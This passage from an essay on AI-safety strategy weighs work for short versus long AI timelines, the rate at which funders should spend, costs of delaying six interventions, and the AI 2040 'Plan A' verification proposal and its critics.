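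The formula assumes that work done today attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that a 1 per cent increase in the work done so far leaves the total 1 per cent larger from then on. In that case only the first and last ratios matter. Multiplying them gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the soon problem. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on the soon problem.

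The guesses differ too much to settle the matter. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for every ratio and 153 with the highest. But the first ratio has clearly changed. Kokotajlo's distribution puts roughly 70 per cent of the probability before 2035, the cutoff for "soon", which raises that ratio from 0.22 to more than 2. With this change, even the growth model favours the soon problem by about seven to one, if the old guess about past work still holds.

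### How fast to spend

Funders face the same choice with money, which they can spend now or invest. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over how companies develop AI, and invests the rest. Both kinds of spending make the world better prepared, which raises the chance of a good outcome slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the best average result across all possible AGI arrival dates.

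Their main inputs were:

- a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 75 per cent by 2072, from the forecasting site Metaculus
- $4 billion to spend, growing by 20 per cent a year at first and eventually by 8.5 per cent
- a discount of 2 per cent a year, for other disasters that would make the work useless
- influence that loses half its strength in a little under three years unless the funder renews it

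"The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work" concluded that funders should spend between 5 and 35 per cent of their capital each year, when they were spending at most 3 per cent. If making AGI safe was moderately difficult, the best rate for the rest of the decade was about 30 per cent a year with a median forecast of AGI arriving in 2030, 12 per cent with a median of 2040 and 10 per cent with a median of 2050.

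The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It handles research by outsiders poorly and doesn't account for the possibility that spending could delay AI. The capital was also less secure than it looked, because over half of the wider fortune used to derive the $4 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the following month.

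Current forecasts put advanced AI much sooner than the model's main input did, a Metaculus forecast that gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving within about eight years. Lifland and colleagues now give AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving within 13 months. Even the model's shortest case put the median arrival date eight years away. A funder who accepts the November forecasts should probably spend faster than 30 per cent a year, if there are enough good projects to fund.

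### Can long-timeline work wait?

Some people argue that short-timeline work should come first because it has to happen now if AI arrives soon, whereas if AI arrives late, there will still be time for the other work. Delaney's list of reasons to act on short timelines includes a similar point, that as evidence comes in, it is easier to move from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse.

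The argument for waiting is sound for work that people can do quickly at any time. Suppose an economist wants to study how governments should share out wealth once AI does most jobs. If that will happen in 2040, the economist loses little by starting in 2035, and will know much more by then about which jobs are disappearing.

The case for waiting fails for work that builds on earlier growth. A community that grows by 20 per cent a year will be about half as large at every later date if it starts four years late (1 ÷ 1.2^4 ≈ 0.48). More money later may not make up the difference, because new members need experienced people to train them. Delaney makes an exception for community building for this reason, and thinks some international agreements may also need a long series of steps. Governments have to agree on what to inspect before engineers can finish the equipment, and then governments have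 to test it on each other's data centres.

Waiting for evidence that timelines are long can also postpone longer-term work indefinitely. Suppose a forecaster gives AI the same chance of arriving every year. Until AI arrives, the forecast for the years ahead stays the same, so anyone who always puts short-timeline work first will never start the longer-term work, even if AI takes 20 years.

Delaney gives other reasons to care about longer timelines. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. Washington may also be more willing to regulate AI under another president. That is a reason to delay some lobbying, but the people who will lobby in 2029 need to gain experience before then.

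A useful test of whether work can wait is whether twice the money in 2032 could produce the same result as an early start. It probably could for the economist's study, but not for building a community or giving an official ten years' experience.

### Ranking six interventions

A reader of Delaney's post suggested a table rating specific actions against timelines, even if only roughly. The table below does this for six interventions. Its lead times and losses are invented for illustration, and the further loss is the loss a year's delay would cause even if AI were still far away.

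| Intervention | Lead time | Further loss from a year's delay | Use if AI arrives earlier than expected | Use if AI arrives later than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy work | 6 months | 10% | High | Low, because companies keep rewriting their policies |
| Draft legislation kept ready | 1 year | 30% | Medium, if a crisis speeds up its passage | High, because updating a draft is easy |
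| Public communication | 2 years | 10% | Medium | Medium, unless it named a date that has passed |
| Verification scheme for an international agreement | 3 years | 15% | Low | High |
| New research field | 5 years | 15% | Low | High |
| Junior political careers | 8 years | 10% | Very low | High, because influence is useful for many purposes |

Delaying draft legislation causes the largest further loss because the draft could miss the new Congress's first session. The figure for a research field corresponds to growth of about 18 per cent a year.

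The lead time for verification is especially uncertain. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. A lead time of three years also allows for some of the negotiation.

The ranking uses two forecasts, each with the same chance of arrival every year. The short one has its median at the end of 2028. That was also Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research in July 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The long one has its median 15 years from now and gives a 21 per cent chance of arrival within five years, close to Ord's estimate. If *g* is the further loss, then:

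Cost of a year's delay = P(*T* > *L*) − (1 − *g*) × P(*T* > *L* + 1)

The results are percentages of what each intervention would be worth if it were certain to be in time:

| Intervention | Short forecast | Rank | Long forecast | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft legislation | 36% | 1 | 32% | 1 |
| Company policy work | 31% | 2 | 14% | 4 |
| Public communication | 18% | 3 | 13% | 5 |
| Verification scheme | 14% | 4 | 16% | 2 |
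| New research field | 7% | 5 | 15% | 3 |
| Junior political careers | 2% | 6 | 10% | 6 |

Draft legislation ranks first on both forecasts, so people who disagree about timelines can still agree to write the bill now. On the short forecast, delaying the slow projects would do little harm because they would probably be too late anyway. On the long forecast, the four interventions in the middle of the ranking are so close that slightly different guesses would reorder them.

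The table assumes that all six would be equally valuable if finished in time, which is surely wrong. If a new research field were worth twice as much as the others, its cost of delay would be 30 per cent on the long forecast, almost level with draft legislation, and 14 per cent on the short forecast, level with the verification scheme. A 20-year-old may also be unable to do anything higher on the list than a political career, so its low rank is of little use to them.

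### Preparing for politics that do not exist yet

The verification scheme is useful only if rival governments decide to cooperate, and they have not yet agreed to do so. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for such an agreement. *AI 2040* recommends this "Plan A" but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

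The two countries would ban the runaway automation of AI research and make companies publish how they train their models. They would let other companies and countries catch up, and would arrange for new data centres to be destroyed if the deal collapsed, so that nobody could use them to race faster than before. Verification depends on finding the chips, and *Introducing Plan A* says the planners expect to locate 98.5 per cent of existing ones. It also says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

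The planners give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. They published it so that a plausible plan would be ready if a crisis created an opportunity to change policy.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the two governments could start today by sending people to check that every machine was switched off. But the data centres would earn nothing during the 6 to 18 months needed to build monitored ones. If the monitoring equipment were ready, existing data centres could keep serving customers while inspectors made sure that nobody used them for large training runs. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

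Preparation can be worthwhile even if the agreement is unlikely. Suppose a shutdown would cost $300 billion (an invented figure) and there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will need the equipment. Having it ready is then worth about $30 billion, several times its likely price. Delay also raises that price, because companies are now building data centres that somebody would later have to refit. Kokotajlo thinks the process would go much more smoothly if it began in 2027 instead of 2029.

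Critics doubt the politics more than the engineering. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. China would want access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Friedman also points out that the planners themselves give the deal a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or badly weakening within ten years, and that much of the verification work has not started or is behind schedule. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions.

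Kokotajlo has accepted part of the criticism. He told Lawfare in August that he may regret a scenario in which nothing important happens before the agreement with China. He now thinks serious American regulation would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. The things still to work out listed in AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* include a version that starts with domestic rules and versions that would be easier to pass.

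These objections count more against the grand bargain than against the preparation. Friedman himself supports verification research, stronger domestic regulators and limited inspections of civilian data centres. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, which would keep the option of cooperation open. Monitoring equipment and government experts would also be useful under a small agreement or a purely American law.

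Other parts of Plan A can wait. The project's list of unfinished work includes a $100 trillion defence budget for the mid-2030s and a way to limit the number of robots. Ord's nearsightedness problem applies fully to work on these now, and if these issues do arise in the 2030s, planners will have far better information by then.

### Who should do what

Delaney advises people inside AI companies and in key government jobs to concentrate on very short timelines, and school students to concentrate on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. The table illustrates why with an invented example in which an adviser at an AI company and a student can each prepare for early or late arrival. It shows what their work would achieve if the case they prepared for came true.

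| | Prepares for early arrival | Prepares for late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 10 | 4 |
| Student | 1 | 6 |

The adviser should prepare for early arrival if its probability is above 29 per cent (4/14), and the student only if it is above 86 per cent (6/7). Between those figures, the adviser should prepare for early arrival and the student for late arrival. At 50 per cent, this split gives them a combined expected value of 8, compared with 5.5 if both prepare for early arrival and 5 if both prepare for late arrival.

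The student therefore shouldn't copy the adviser just because the adviser knows more about AI. The student can trust the adviser's forecast completely and still go to university.

The student and the adviser can't easily split their time between the two kinds of work. The student won't get far in a political career if they leave it every six months to help with an emergency, and the adviser's influence depends on being present when the company makes a decision. A funder can pay for both kinds of work, and can move next year's money without asking anyone to start a new career.

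*Timing of existential risk mitigation* argues that a balanced set of projects must cover several time frames because each requires different work. Ord likewise concludes in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about timelines matters even more for a community's joint plans than for one person's.

Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns suggests how to divide money between preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival. If each doubling of spending adds the same chance of success in both cases, and success is equally valuable in both, total spending on each case should be proportional to its probability. Suppose a funder with $50 million thinks early arrival is 60 per cent likely, and other funders already spend $80 million on early arrival and $20 million on late. Of the combined $150 million, $90 million should go to early arrival and $60 million to late. The funder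 should therefore give $10 million to early arrival and $40 million to late, even though early arrival is more likely.

To do this, funders need to know what others are funding, and Delaney suggests that someone measure how much of the AI safety community's effort goes to each timeline. Funders also need people willing to do work that will probably look pointless afterwards. Cotton-Barratt noted how hard it is to ask someone to spend 20 years preparing for an event that probably won't happen in that time. Funders can make this work less risky for the people who do it by offering long grants.
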